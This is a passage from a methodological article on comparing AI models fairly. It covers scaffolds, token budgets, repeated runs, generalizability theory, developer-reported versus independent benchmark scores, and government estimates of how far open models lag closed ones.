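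Giving every model the same tools can take extra work on one of them. Starace's testing software could not combine Gemini's built-in web search with his other tools, so he had to patch it before Gemini could use the same combination as the other models. A tester who spent equal hours on each model might have stopped before finding the fault and recorded its effects as a weakness of Gemini.

With closed models, the problem is often access, which more spending doesn't solve. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but the customer controls only part of the process and the developer can reject training data it considers dangerous. Outsiders can't fine-tune many closed models at all. OpenAI could fine-tune gpt-oss freely to find out how dangerous it might become, but an outsider can't do the same to a closed model used for comparison. The outsider can still improve the prompt, add worked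 examples to it, build a better scaffold or let the model make several attempts. The hidden-ability experiments suggest that these methods will sometimes reveal a model's full ability and sometimes miss much of it.

Equal returns from further effort are a better target than equal spending. The tester keeps working on each model until more effort adds little, and reports how much the last round of work added. If another week of work raised one model's score by half a point and the other's by 6 points, the second score could still change a lot, regardless of how much was spent on each model. As with token budgets, a score that has stopped rising doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit, because a new idea can raise the score again.

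Readers can judge the remaining imbalance if the tester reports each model's score before and after any fine-tuning or extra elicitation, along with how many configurations were tried, how many examples the fine-tuning used and who did it. Suppose a developer's model scores 50 with ordinary prompting and 62 after fine-tuning, while a closed comparator scores 55 with ordinary prompting. The comparator leads by 5 points when both are prompted ordinarily, and it would need to gain more than 7 points from fine-tuning to overtake the fine-tuned model. That is plausible given that the developer's model gained 12, although the LSTM and RHN results show that one model's gain can be a poor guide to another's. Readers who see only the 62 and the 55 can't tell that the comparator might lead if both models were fine-tuned.

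## Checking whether a ranking survives a change of setup

Most evaluators can't match budgets, tools, access, grading and elicitation all at once when comparing two models. But they can vary the parts of the setup that differ and check whether the same model stays ahead.

### Running every model in every scaffold

The most informative check is to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which statisticians call a crossed design. It shows directly whether the interaction between scaffold and model is large enough to reverse a ranking, as it was in the invented two-by-two table.

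Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open models on SWE-bench Verified in every combination of two scaffolds and two temperatures. They ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. They set temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, to 0 and to the value each model's maker recommends. They wrote one scaffold, nano-agent, themselves, so they could be sure that no model had trained in it. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned for coding, had trained in the other scaffold, R2E-Gym, which has more features. The table gives average scores at temperature 0.

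| Model | nano-agent | R2E-Gym |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-2 | 63.8% | 35.4% |
| DeepSWE-preview | 20.4% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.4% | 22.3% |

Devstral-2 comes first in both scaffolds, although its lead over DeepSWE shrinks from 43 points to 16. DeepSWE leads Qwen by 4 points in nano-agent but trails it by 3 in R2E-Gym, the scaffold DeepSWE trained in. Each score is an average of ten runs, so chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain either difference between DeepSWE and Qwen.

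At the recommended temperatures, DeepSWE does much better and leads Qwen by 10.5 points in R2E-Gym. It also nearly ties with Devstral-2 there, at 34.4% against 34.9%, but trails it by 32 points in nano-agent. Someone who saw only the R2E-Gym results at those temperatures would think Devstral-2 and DeepSWE were equally good.

### When some runs are impossible

An evaluator often can't run all the combinations because a developer has published a score for its new model without releasing the model or its scaffold. The evaluator can still vary the suspected factor on the comparator alone. This gives the comparator's score in the other model's setup, which is the missing measurement in the first identity.

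Suppose a new model scored 62 with a budget of 50 million tokens, and an older model scored 55 with 10 million. The evaluator reruns the older model with 50 million. If it scores 57, the new model still leads by 5 points, and the difference in budget accounts for 2 of the original 7 points. If it scores 64, the older model leads, and the published ranking came from the difference in budget. Either result applies only to the larger budget, because nobody has run the new model with 10 million tokens.

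A good first factor to check is one that differs a lot between the two setups and could plausibly change the score by more than the gap between the models. Almost anything could explain a 2-point gap, but only a few factors, such as a missing tool or a very small budget, could explain a 30-point gap.

Changing one factor at a time can miss effects that appear only when two factors change together. On ComtradeBench, for example, the scores separated the models only after Zhang and colleagues changed both the scaffold and the grading. An evaluator who tried each change separately could have concluded that neither mattered.

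### Repeating runs

A model's score varies from run to run even when the setup stays the same. Bjarnason and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model, scaffold and temperature, running each ten times. Within each combination, the best run scored between 2.2 and 6.0 points higher than the worst. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5.

Setting the temperature to 0 did not remove this variation, and for Qwen in nano-agent the standard deviation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. In theory a model at temperature 0 always picks its most likely next token, but rounding errors and the way servers group requests can change which token that is. On one task, two runs of Qwen at temperature 0 produced the same 93 tokens and then worded the next step slightly differently. One run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the other searched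 the whole directory and solved the task.

The number of repeats an evaluator needs depends on the size of the difference. For a standard deviation of σ points and a true difference of δ points, the usual formula is

runs per model = 15.7 × (σ/δ)²

rounded up. With that many runs, a test has an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. It gives the same numbers as the table that Bjarnason and colleagues publish. To check whether a lead changes between two scaffolds, an evaluator has to compare four uncertain scores instead of two, which doubles the number of runs needed for each. The table uses their median standard deviation of 1.5 points.

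| True difference | Runs per model to detect a lead | Runs per model and scaffold to detect a change in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 | 71 |
| 2 points | 9 | 18 |
| 5 points | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 |

Checking whether a 2-point lead disappears in another scaffold therefore takes 18 runs of the whole benchmark for each of the four combinations of model and scaffold, or 72 runs in total, so evaluators can check for large interactions but rarely for small ones. These figures are for a benchmark of 500 tasks. With 50 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be about three times as large, so an evaluator would need about ten times as many runs.

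Repeated runs reduce only the random variation in scores on a fixed set of tasks. A model could beat another in every rerun of the same 500 tasks and still lose to it on 500 new ones, or on the original tasks in a different scaffold.

### Reading transcripts and reporting the range

An unexpectedly low score for one combination of model and scaffold is a reason to read the transcripts before interpreting it. Devstral-2, for example, dropped 28 points in R2E-Gym. At temperature 0 in that scaffold, it solved 35% of tasks on an average attempt but about 60% at least once in five attempts, the largest such gain in the study. The model can evidently solve many of these tasks but often doesn't. It may be inconsistent, or a technical problem may affect many runs, such as tool calls in a format the scaffold doesn't accept. The connection is another possible cause, because Bjarnason and colleagues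 reached Devstral-2 through its maker's hosted service but ran the other two models on their own machines.

An evaluator can read a random sample of failed runs from every combination of model and setup and sort them into wrong answers and technical failures. The sample should include combinations with good scores, because reading only the surprising ones would find faults only where the evaluator already expected them. An evaluator who can't repeat the broken runs can report the score with and without them, as Starace did after a defect ended 314 of his runs.

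The final report should give the score for every combination and the smallest and largest lead. Devstral-2 led DeepSWE by 32 and 43 points in nano-agent and by 0.5 and 16 points in R2E-Gym. It was ahead in all four setups, and the size of its lead depended mostly on the scaffold. This summary is more useful than the average lead of 23 points, which isn't close to any of the four. The report should also state how many setups the evaluator tried, since a range tends to widen as more are added.

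The range of scores can also be informative within a single setup. Zhang and colleagues generated many versions of each ComtradeBench task from different random seeds. With the new scaffold and grading, GPT-4o ranked fifth of eight models by average score but got 0 on its worst seed, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787. Somebody who needs a dependable agent might therefore choose a different model than they would from averages alone.

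### Estimating how far a ranking will carry over

A crossed design shows whether a ranking holds in the scaffolds an evaluator has tried. Generalizability theory, a branch of measurement statistics, estimates how well the ranking would hold in others. Psychologists developed the theory for problems such as exam marking, where a student's mark depends partly on the questions and the examiner. Hardy and colleagues apply it to AI agents, treating tasks like exam questions and scaffolds like examiners.

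The method divides the variation in results into components:

- Model variance is how much models differ in ability, averaged over all tasks and scaffolds.
- Task variance is how much tasks differ in difficulty.
- Scaffold variance is how much scaffolds differ in the help they give to models in general.
- Model-task variance comes from models being unusually good or bad at particular tasks.
- Model-scaffold variance comes from scaffolds suiting some models better than others.
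- Task-scaffold variance comes from scaffolds suiting some tasks better than others.
- Residual variance is whatever remains, including chance differences between runs.

An agent either solves a task or fails, so Hardy and colleagues measure these in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance of success is 0 on this scale, 73% is 1 and 88% is 2. Their statistical model fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.29.

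To rank models, one compares their results in the same scaffold on the same tasks. For models A and B in scaffold s, the log-odds on a task are

A's log-odds = baseline + task + s + (task with s) + A + (A with task) + (A with s)

B's log-odds = baseline + task + s + (task with s) + B + (B with task) + (B with s)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the first four terms, because they are the same for both models. A scaffold that helps every model equally therefore doesn't change the ranking. The interaction terms remain, because "A with s" and "B with s" are different numbers. If s suits A, A's advantage appears on every task, so adding more tasks doesn't remove it.

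For t tasks and s scaffolds, with every model run on all of them, the reliability of the model ranking is

reliability = model variance / (model variance + model-task variance/t + model-scaffold variance/s + residual variance/(t × s))

It runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in models' measured standing that reflects lasting differences between them. Adding tasks reduces the second and fourth terms of the denominator, but only adding scaffolds reduces the third.

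Suppose a hypothetical benchmark has a model variance of 1, a model-task variance of 1, a model-scaffold variance of 0.5 and a residual variance of 3.29. With 100 tasks and one scaffold, the reliability is 1/(1 + 0.01 + 0.5 + 0.033), or 0.65.

| Tasks | Scaffolds | Runs per model | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.65 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 0.67 |
| 33 | 3 | 99 | 0.81 |
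| 100 | 3 | 300 | 0.84 |

Using unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by only 0.02, because nearly all the error comes from having a single scaffold. Spreading about the same number of runs over three scaffolds raises the reliability to 0.81. If the effects follow bell curves, as the method assumes, a test with a reliability of 0.65 puts a random pair of models in the right order about 80% of the time, and a test with a reliability of 0.84 does so about 87% of the time.

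These figures assume that both models use the same scaffolds. In published comparisons, each model often runs in its own scaffold, and the scaffold terms then no longer cancel. If the scaffold variance in the example is 0.5, adding it back to the denominator lowers the reliability with 100 tasks from 0.65 to 0.49.

### Results for agent benchmarks

Hardy and colleagues analysed 22 benchmarks but give separate estimates only for the nine from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cover 54 models, 13 scaffolds and 29,923 runs. They used the other 13, from Harbor-Index, together as a check. The table gives reliability for ranking fixed pairs of model and scaffold, for ranking the underlying models, and for ranking models with unlimited tasks.

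| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Fixed pairs | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.972 | 0.841 | 0.892 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.975 | 0.811 | 0.840 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.987 | 0.628 | 0.683 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.572 | 0.669 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.993 | 0.543 | 0.552 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.994 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
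| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.990 | 0.318 | 0.325 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.935 | 0.182 | 0.210 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.974 | 0.148 | 0.153 |

Fixed model-scaffold pairs are ranked much more reliably because compatibility between model and scaffold counts as signal rather than error. By the same bell-curve calculation, a reliability of 0.148 means that two randomly chosen models would be ranked in the right order about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

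Unlimited tasks would raise the reliability by at most 0.097, on τ-bench Airline. Online-Mind2Web already has 300 tasks and would gain only 0.005.

Hardy and colleagues also estimate how closely two randomly chosen scaffolds would agree about the same models on the same tasks, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement). The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard. At 0.151, two scaffolds would rank a random pair of models in the same order about 55% of the time.

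The figures in the "Models" column appear to describe rankings made with a single scaffold. With the variance shares published for GAIA, the formula gives 0.34 for one scaffold and 0.51 for two, and the reported figure is 0.318. If that reading is right, adding scaffolds would raise the figures considerably. To reach 0.75 with unlimited tasks, an evaluator would need about 7 scaffolds on GAIA and 17 on Online-Mind2Web. Few evaluators could run that many, so a more realistic aim is to limit the conclusion to the scaffolds they used.

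Spreading tasks over several benchmarks helps show which model is the better agent in general. For the same number of tasks, Hardy and colleagues project a reliability of about 0.44 with one benchmark and 0.75 with all nine. About 14 tasks per benchmark would reach roughly 0.71 and cost about $8,000, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set. But this applies to ability across areas such as web browsing, scientific coding and airline bookings. Comparing models on hacking would require several hacking benchmarks instead.

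### How far to trust these estimates

The estimates of scaffold effects are imprecise because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. The 95% interval for agreement between scaffolds on Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577, which is consistent with anything from almost no agreement to moderate agreement. On CORE-Bench Hard it runs from 0.631 to 0.947. The two intervals don't overlap, which suggests that scaffolds matter more on some benchmarks than on others.

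Some benchmarks have even less data than the number of scaffolds suggests. USACO has 13 models and 14 pairs of model and scaffold, so only one model ran in both scaffolds. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, two of 24 models did. A single model can't show whether scaffolds rank models differently, so the USACO figure of 0.375 depends heavily on the statistical assumptions. Online-Mind2Web allows a better comparison because ten of its 13 models ran in both scaffolds.

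Eleven of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, while one general-purpose scaffold appears on eight of the nine. Many of the comparisons are therefore between that scaffold and one built for the benchmark. Those two probably differ more than two general coding agents would, so an evaluator choosing between Codex and OpenCode might find that the rankings agree more than these figures suggest.

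Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the models in the invented example were closer in ability, with a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the reliability with 100 tasks and one scaffold would fall from 0.65 to 0.32 on the same benchmark. Hardy and colleagues make the same point about leading models, which are often similar. Low reliability can therefore mean that the models are hard to tell apart. Even then, two models that differ greatly may rank in the same order in almost any scaffold.

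A reliable ranking doesn't show that the scores are reliable. A scaffold that adds 10 points to every model's score leaves the order unchanged but could push one of the models over a capability threshold. To calculate the reliability of scores, the scaffold and task variances have to go back into the denominator. Hardy and colleagues find that scores are less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks, and conclude that these data have too little signal for any absolute score to be reliable. Their calculations use percentages rather than log-odds, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable.

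### An apparent counterexample

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that rank order stays stable when scaffolds change. Ndzomga used eight benchmarks, seven from the leaderboard that Hardy and colleagues analysed, to test whether a small selection of tasks can replace a full benchmark. In one experiment, he set aside all results from one scaffold, selected tasks using the results from the others, and checked whether those tasks ranked the agents in the set-aside scaffold in the same order as the full benchmark.

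The selected tasks usually ranked agents correctly when a whole scaffold was held out. With the best selection method for each benchmark, the rank correlation averaged 0.92, and about 90% of pairs of agents were in the right order. The same tasks were much worse at predicting agents' scores on the full benchmark. Their predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores, compared with 90% when only one agent was held out at a time.

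This is compatible with the low agreement between scaffolds, because Ndzomga compares two rankings from the same scaffold, one from a subset of the tasks and one from all of them. In the invented two-by-two table, model A wins in setup a and model B wins in setup b. A selection of tasks that preserved both results would pass his test perfectly, even though changing the setup reverses the ranking. On Online-Mind2Web, the ranking from his selected tasks had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full-task ranking in the set-aside scaffold, although the estimated agreement between scaffolds is only 0.151.

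Ndzomga argues that faults in a benchmark affect rankings less than scores, because stretching or shifting the whole scale doesn't change the order. This holds for a scaffold that affects every model in the same way, which is also why the scaffold term cancelled above, but not for a scaffold that favours some models.

The correlations are also somewhat inflated. The selected tasks are part of the full benchmark, so the two rankings share some of their data. The 0.92 figure uses whichever selection method turned out best for each benchmark, while the average over all methods is 0.87. This test covered seven of the eight benchmarks, and six of those have only two scaffolds, so for those six the tasks were selected using results from just one scaffold.

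Ndzomga's method could nevertheless make a crossed design affordable. A median run of the 50 tasks in SWE-bench Verified Mini costs $163, and the most expensive costs $1,600. Ndzomga recommends keeping only the tasks that 30% to 70% of earlier agents solved, since tasks that nearly every agent solves or fails do little to distinguish better agents from worse ones. This removes 44% to 70% of the tasks, and an evaluator could spend the savings on a second scaffold. In the invented example, going from 100 tasks in one scaffold to 50 tasks in each of two would raise the reliability from 0.65 to 0.77 for the same number of runs, before counting any benefit from choosing better tasks.

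The selection needs full results from at least five to ten earlier agents, and it can go out of date. A task that half of last year's agents solved may be easy for every new model and so no longer distinguish between them. Ndzomga advises returning to the full benchmark after a large jump in ability, but that is often when people most want to compare a new model with an old one.

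## Working out which model the setup favours

Some differences between two setups remain after an evaluator has matched and rerun everything possible. A rival model may be available only with its refusals switched on, or its published score may come from a scaffold that nobody else has. The evaluator can often work out which model such a difference helps, even without knowing how much it helps.

The evaluator lists every known difference between the two setups and gives each one a sign: plus if it raises model A's score relative to model B's, minus if it lowers it, zero if it affects both equally, and a question mark if the effect is unknown. If every sign is a plus or a zero, matching the setups would leave A's lead the same or shrink it. In that case, a small lead is weak evidence that A is better, but if A is behind, it would be at least as far behind in matched setups. When the signs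 conflict, the evaluator also needs to know how large each effect is.

The sign describes the effect on the gap between the two models' scores, so a fault that lowers both can still get a zero. METR identified seven faulty tasks while evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. Removing them lengthened that model's time horizon by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, and GPT-5's by the same proportion, so the faulty tasks had not favoured either model.

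The list also depends on what the comparison is for. Refusals belong on it when the aim is to measure ability, but not when a buyer is choosing between two products.

The best evidence of which model a setup favours is a measurement of the setup's effect on the same two models. The next best is a measurement on similar models, and then an argument from how the setup works. A tester's stake in the result is a reason to check for bias, but it doesn't show that there is any.

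### Signing the launch table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's launch post for Astra has 40 rows of results, and the footnotes give enough detail to work out which model the setup favours in several of them. The table below compares Astra with the highest-scoring Claude model in each row.

| Benchmark | Astra | Best Claude | Difference in setup | Model it helps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | 30.2% | OpenAI's context management for Astra, the Standard harness for Claude | Astra | Astra scores 62.7% with the Standard harness |
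| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% | No six-hour limit for Astra | Astra | OpenAI reports little effect |
| ExploitGym | 42.4% | 30.4% | No production safeguards on Astra, reduced safeguards on Claude | Astra, if either | No measurement |
| FrontierCode Main | 53.3% | 53.5% | Extra coding instructions for Astra | Probably Astra | No measurement |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | 70.2% | OpenAI ran Astra, the benchmark's authors ran Claude | Probably Astra | Indirect |
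| BenchCAD | 95.9% | 84.3% | Three changes to the test for Claude | Unknown | None |
| HealthBench Professional | 63.4% | 60.9% | An OpenAI model marks every answer | Unknown | None |

ARC-AGI-3 is the only row where somebody has measured the setup's effect on one of the two models. With both models on the Standard harness, the gap falls from 70 points to 32. A more elaborate scaffold might remove the rest. In Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, Claude Opus 5 completes every level of 25 games after writing 734 scripts to analyse them. That result isn't comparable with the official 30.2%, because it comes from different games and a scaffold with a command line and file tools. Strands Agents also has an interest in the comparison, since a low official score makes its scaffold look more useful.

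On ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Astra's 12-point lead probably survives the differences in setup. OpenAI lifted the time limit for its own models but says they are fast enough that this makes little difference. The Claude score listed under Fable 5.1 comes from Mythos, which OpenAI describes as Fable with fewer safeguards. Using Mythos helps Claude compared with testing the public model, though any remaining safeguards could still have lowered its score.

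Knowing the direction of a bias can strengthen a conclusion, as the FrontierCode results show. Astra ran with instructions, similar to those in Codex, to avoid unnecessary files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says that it did not optimise them for the test. The instructions probably helped Astra more than they hurt it, yet it still scored 0.2 points below Claude Fable 5. This result therefore does not support the claim that Astra is the better coder of the two. Astra's lead of 2.4 points over the newer Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret, because the instructions could account for all of it.

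The OSWorld 2.0 lead is also 2.4 points. OpenAI took Claude Opus 5's result from the OSWorld 2.0 team, which used the official settings, and did not use Anthropic's own version with modified tasks and grading. This is a reasonable way to avoid one bias, but another remains because OpenAI had more reason and more time to find the best settings for Astra than the OSWorld 2.0 team had for Opus 5.

It is unclear which model the BenchCAD setup favours. If Anthropic's three changes repaired unfair tasks, they raised Claude's score and understate Astra's lead, but if they made the test stricter, they overstate it. The direction of bias is also unclear for HealthBench Professional, because OpenAI used GPT-5.4 to mark the answers. A marker from the same company might give higher scores to Astra's style of answer, but OpenAI gives no comparison with another marker.

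OpenAI reports the best score from any level of reasoning effort, which slightly raises many of its scores. According to TNW, an embargoed draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. That matches Astra's score at max effort, so publishing the high-effort score instead added 1.3 points. A rival whose score comes from a single effort level doesn't get this benefit.

Applying the same limit to two models can still favour one of them. On OpenAI's test of recent browser flaws, Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5% under the same cap of 300 turns. OpenAI says that the cap held Sol back, and that Sol reached 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that higher score reduces Astra's lead from 33.5 points to 27.5, which is still large.

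Working out which model each listed difference favours can't correct for missing results. OpenAI's table includes the Coding Agent Index from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, but the cell for Fable 5.1 is empty. TNW reports that Fable 5.1 leads that index at 70, three points above Astra. The cell may be empty only because Artificial Analysis hadn't finished the run in time. OpenAI also included results where Astra does worse, such as Humanity's Last Exam with tools, where it scores 57.2% and Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%.

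### Developers' figures against independent runs

At a product launch, a developer benefits from a high score for its own model, and it also knows that model better than anyone else does. Both would tilt the published comparison in the model's favour, so when a model does better in its developer's own tests, we can't tell from that result whether the cause was the developer's incentive or its knowledge of the model.

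Terminal-Bench 2.1 allows a direct check because two rivals published scores for the same models. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) collects these scores, and Vals AI, an independent tester, adds a score for Sol.

| Model | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's score | Vals AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 84.3% | |
| Claude Fable 5 | 84.3% | 83.4% | |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% | 78.9% | |
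| GPT-5.6 Sol | | 88.8% | 85.8% |

Anthropic scores its own models higher than OpenAI does in all three cases, by 2.8 points on average. Anthropic used mini-SWE-agent for these runs, so Claude Code can't explain the difference. OpenAI's score for Sol is 3 points higher than the one in Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), which used a shared scaffold called Terminus 2. All four differences are in the expected direction, but the three Claude results share the same testers and probably much of the same setup, so they are closer to one observation than three. The differences are also within the 6 points by which changing memory limits alone shifted a Claude model's score on an earlier version of this benchmark.

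Differences of this size can still change which company appears to be ahead. In OpenAI's figures, GPT-5.5 beats Mythos 5 by 88.0% to 84.3%. Another table from R&D World (2026), compiled from each company's own documents, has Mythos 5 ahead by 88.0% to 83.4%. The 83.4% figure for GPT-5.5 comes from its original launch, when OpenAI ran it in Codex.

OpenAI later raised GPT-5.5's reported score from 83.4% to 88.0%, which worked against its interest in selling the next model, Sol. The change cut Sol's improvement over GPT-5.5 from 5.4 points to 0.8. A developer that improves its setup and reruns its old model can therefore make its new model look less impressive, while running only the new model on the improved setup biases the comparison in the new model's favour.

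In other cases, developers' scores are no higher than outsiders'. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Epoch AI found that developers' scores match those from independent runs. Developers have less room to choose a favourable setup when the model only has to answer a question. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes in its own scaffold and less than an hour in Codex, the developer's product, although it could not use exactly the same tasks for both.

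An independent evaluator also makes choices that affect the ranking. Version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which OpenAI reproduced at launch, has Claude Opus 5 ahead of GPT-6 Astra by 63.1 to 61.2. Artificial Analysis's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* uses version 4.3 and has Astra ahead by 53 to 51. The order changed because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in the index.

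The Astra launch post is also unusual because people saved several versions of it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies for Fortune, and TNW summarises the five changes she found. Claude Fable 5.1's FrontierMath score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Astra's rate of false statements fell from 4.2% to 2% and later returned to 4.2%. Sol's ExploitBench score doubled and two Claude models' HealthBench Professional scores rose, which made Astra look worse by comparison.

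A launch-day copy of OpenAI's scores in *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks Explained* (Zeeb, 2026) suggests further changes to Astra's disadvantage. On GeneBench Pro, the copy has Astra at 37.8% and Sol at 28.7%, while OpenAI's post now has 37.1% and 32.3%, so Astra's lead has fallen from 9.1 points to 4.8. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Astra's score has risen by 0.2 points and Claude Fable 5's by 2.5. Zeeb credits some scores elsewhere to the wrong models, so his copy is weaker evidence than the archived ones.

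Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers, told Fortune that repeated revisions looked like "benchmaxxing", meaning rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI offered a more innocent explanation, that the model version, scaffold and grading are often still changing in the last hours before a launch. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points, which could explain the small edits but probably not a fall of nearly 10 points in a rival's score. TNW judges that the edits mostly favoured Astra, but a few changes in one post are weak evidence about OpenAI's motives and even weaker evidence about other developers.

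On agent tasks, developers' published scores seem to run a few points above what others get from the same models. The evidence comes from a handful of models that have both figures, too few to estimate a standard correction. Subtracting 3 points from every developer's published score would be wrong for GPQA-Diamond and could be far too little for ARC-AGI-3.

### What outside testers miss

An outside score that falls below the developer's may itself be too low. In February 2026, Epoch AI replaced its scaffold for SWE-bench Verified, upgraded the test environments and raised the token limits. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that key models scored significantly higher when rerun, so the earlier results had understated what those models could do. Someone who had compared those earlier results with developers' figures would have blamed the developers for a gap partly due to Epoch AI's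 setup.

Epoch AI changed the scaffold, environments and limits together, so the higher scores don't show which change mattered most. It now leaves the older results out of its default graph. This prevents readers from comparing an old model's score from before the upgrade with a new model's score from after it, which would exaggerate progress.

The new scaffold may still favour some developers because it includes a text editor in Anthropic's format and a tool for applying code changes in OpenAI's format. Epoch AI chose these tools because they belong to the two leading coding interfaces and other developers often adopt them. A model trained with different tools could be at a disadvantage, but nobody has measured how large that disadvantage is. The limits of 2 million new tokens and 20 million cached ones are less of a concern, since models reach them only when something has gone wrong, such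 as the model getting stuck in a loop.

Outside testers also have limited time, and often less information than a developer has. This probably leaves all models below their best, though not equally. Epoch AI found that weaker models depend more on the scaffold and that hosts serve new open models worse, so outside tests probably understate a new open model's performance relative to a leading closed one's.

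The developer's cooperation can add another bias. For METR's evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique known to improve performance drastically. If METR compared that model with one from a company that had given no such help, the difference in information would favour OpenAI's model. A tester could reduce this bias by asking both companies the same questions and reporting which answered.

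### Government comparisons of open and closed models

Governments want to know how far open models lag behind closed ones, because anyone can remove the safeguards from an open model once its weights are public. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of 4 to 7 months. On short hacking tasks, the open model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier. On a 32-step task in a simulated company network, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier. In 2025, UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months.

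Every model had the same token limits: five attempts of 2.5 million tokens on each short task, and ten runs of up to 100 million tokens on the network. A small shared limit usually hides part of a stronger model's lead, which would make the lag look too short. UK AISI checked for this by repeating the short-task test with 50 million tokens and more tasks, and GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro still matched the same closed models.

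Other differences probably make the measured lag too long. UK AISI reached the open models through outside hosting companies rather than their makers, and did no elicitation specific to them. It says it probably underestimates their full ability slightly as a result. The test also didn't include fine-tuning on hacking tasks, which an attacker could do with an open model.

Runs with the same number of tokens also differ greatly in cost. UK AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run costs $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if success depends partly on luck, but much less if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

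Refusals had little effect on the open models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and UK AISI asked again. If safeguards reduced any closed model's performance, the measured lag would be too short, but UK AISI gives no figures for this effect.

The known differences therefore mostly suggest that open models lag by somewhat less than 4 to 7 months in what an attacker could do. A shorter lag would strengthen UK AISI's conclusion that defenders have only a short time to prepare, so that conclusion doesn't depend on removing this bias. But 4 months is probably too high to treat as a guaranteed minimum.

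The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about 2 months. CAISI gave all models the same ReAct agent and token budgets, and it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. The table compares V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models it roughly matched in DeepSeek's report.

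| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | 63% | −17 |
| PortBench (translating programs) | 44% | 60% | −16 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 32% | 46% | −14 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74% | 79% | −5 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 91% | −1 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | +1 |
| FrontierScience | 74% | 72% | +2 |
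| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | +2 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | +5 |

DeepSeek's model leads on four benchmarks and trails badly on three. CAISI weights its five subject areas equally, so for this model the hacking and puzzle benchmarks each carry a full area's weight, while three mathematics benchmarks share one area's weight. The choice of tests therefore explains much of the disagreement between the 2-month and 8-month estimates. DeepSeek had an interest in choosing favourable benchmarks. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it cannot fairly be accused of picking unfavourable ones after the fact.

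CAISI also took precautions against bad hosting. It ran the model on rented hardware with DeepSeek's recommended settings, kept the model's reasoning between steps, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond. Matching that score rules out a serious general fault, but GPQA-Diamond consists of isolated questions, so it would not reveal a problem with tool calls over many steps. Such a problem could lower the scores for hacking and program translation. It is unlikely to explain the whole lag, because DeepSeek's model also trails by 17 points on the abstract puzzles.

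The shared budget and agent could bias the result either way. CAISI allowed 1 million weighted tokens per task for hacking and program translation, which may have cut off tasks that only the stronger models could have finished, making the lag look too short. But a basic agent may hurt a weaker model more, which would make the lag look too long. It is unclear which effect is larger. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. The hacking score is also less certain because CAISI ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest statistically.

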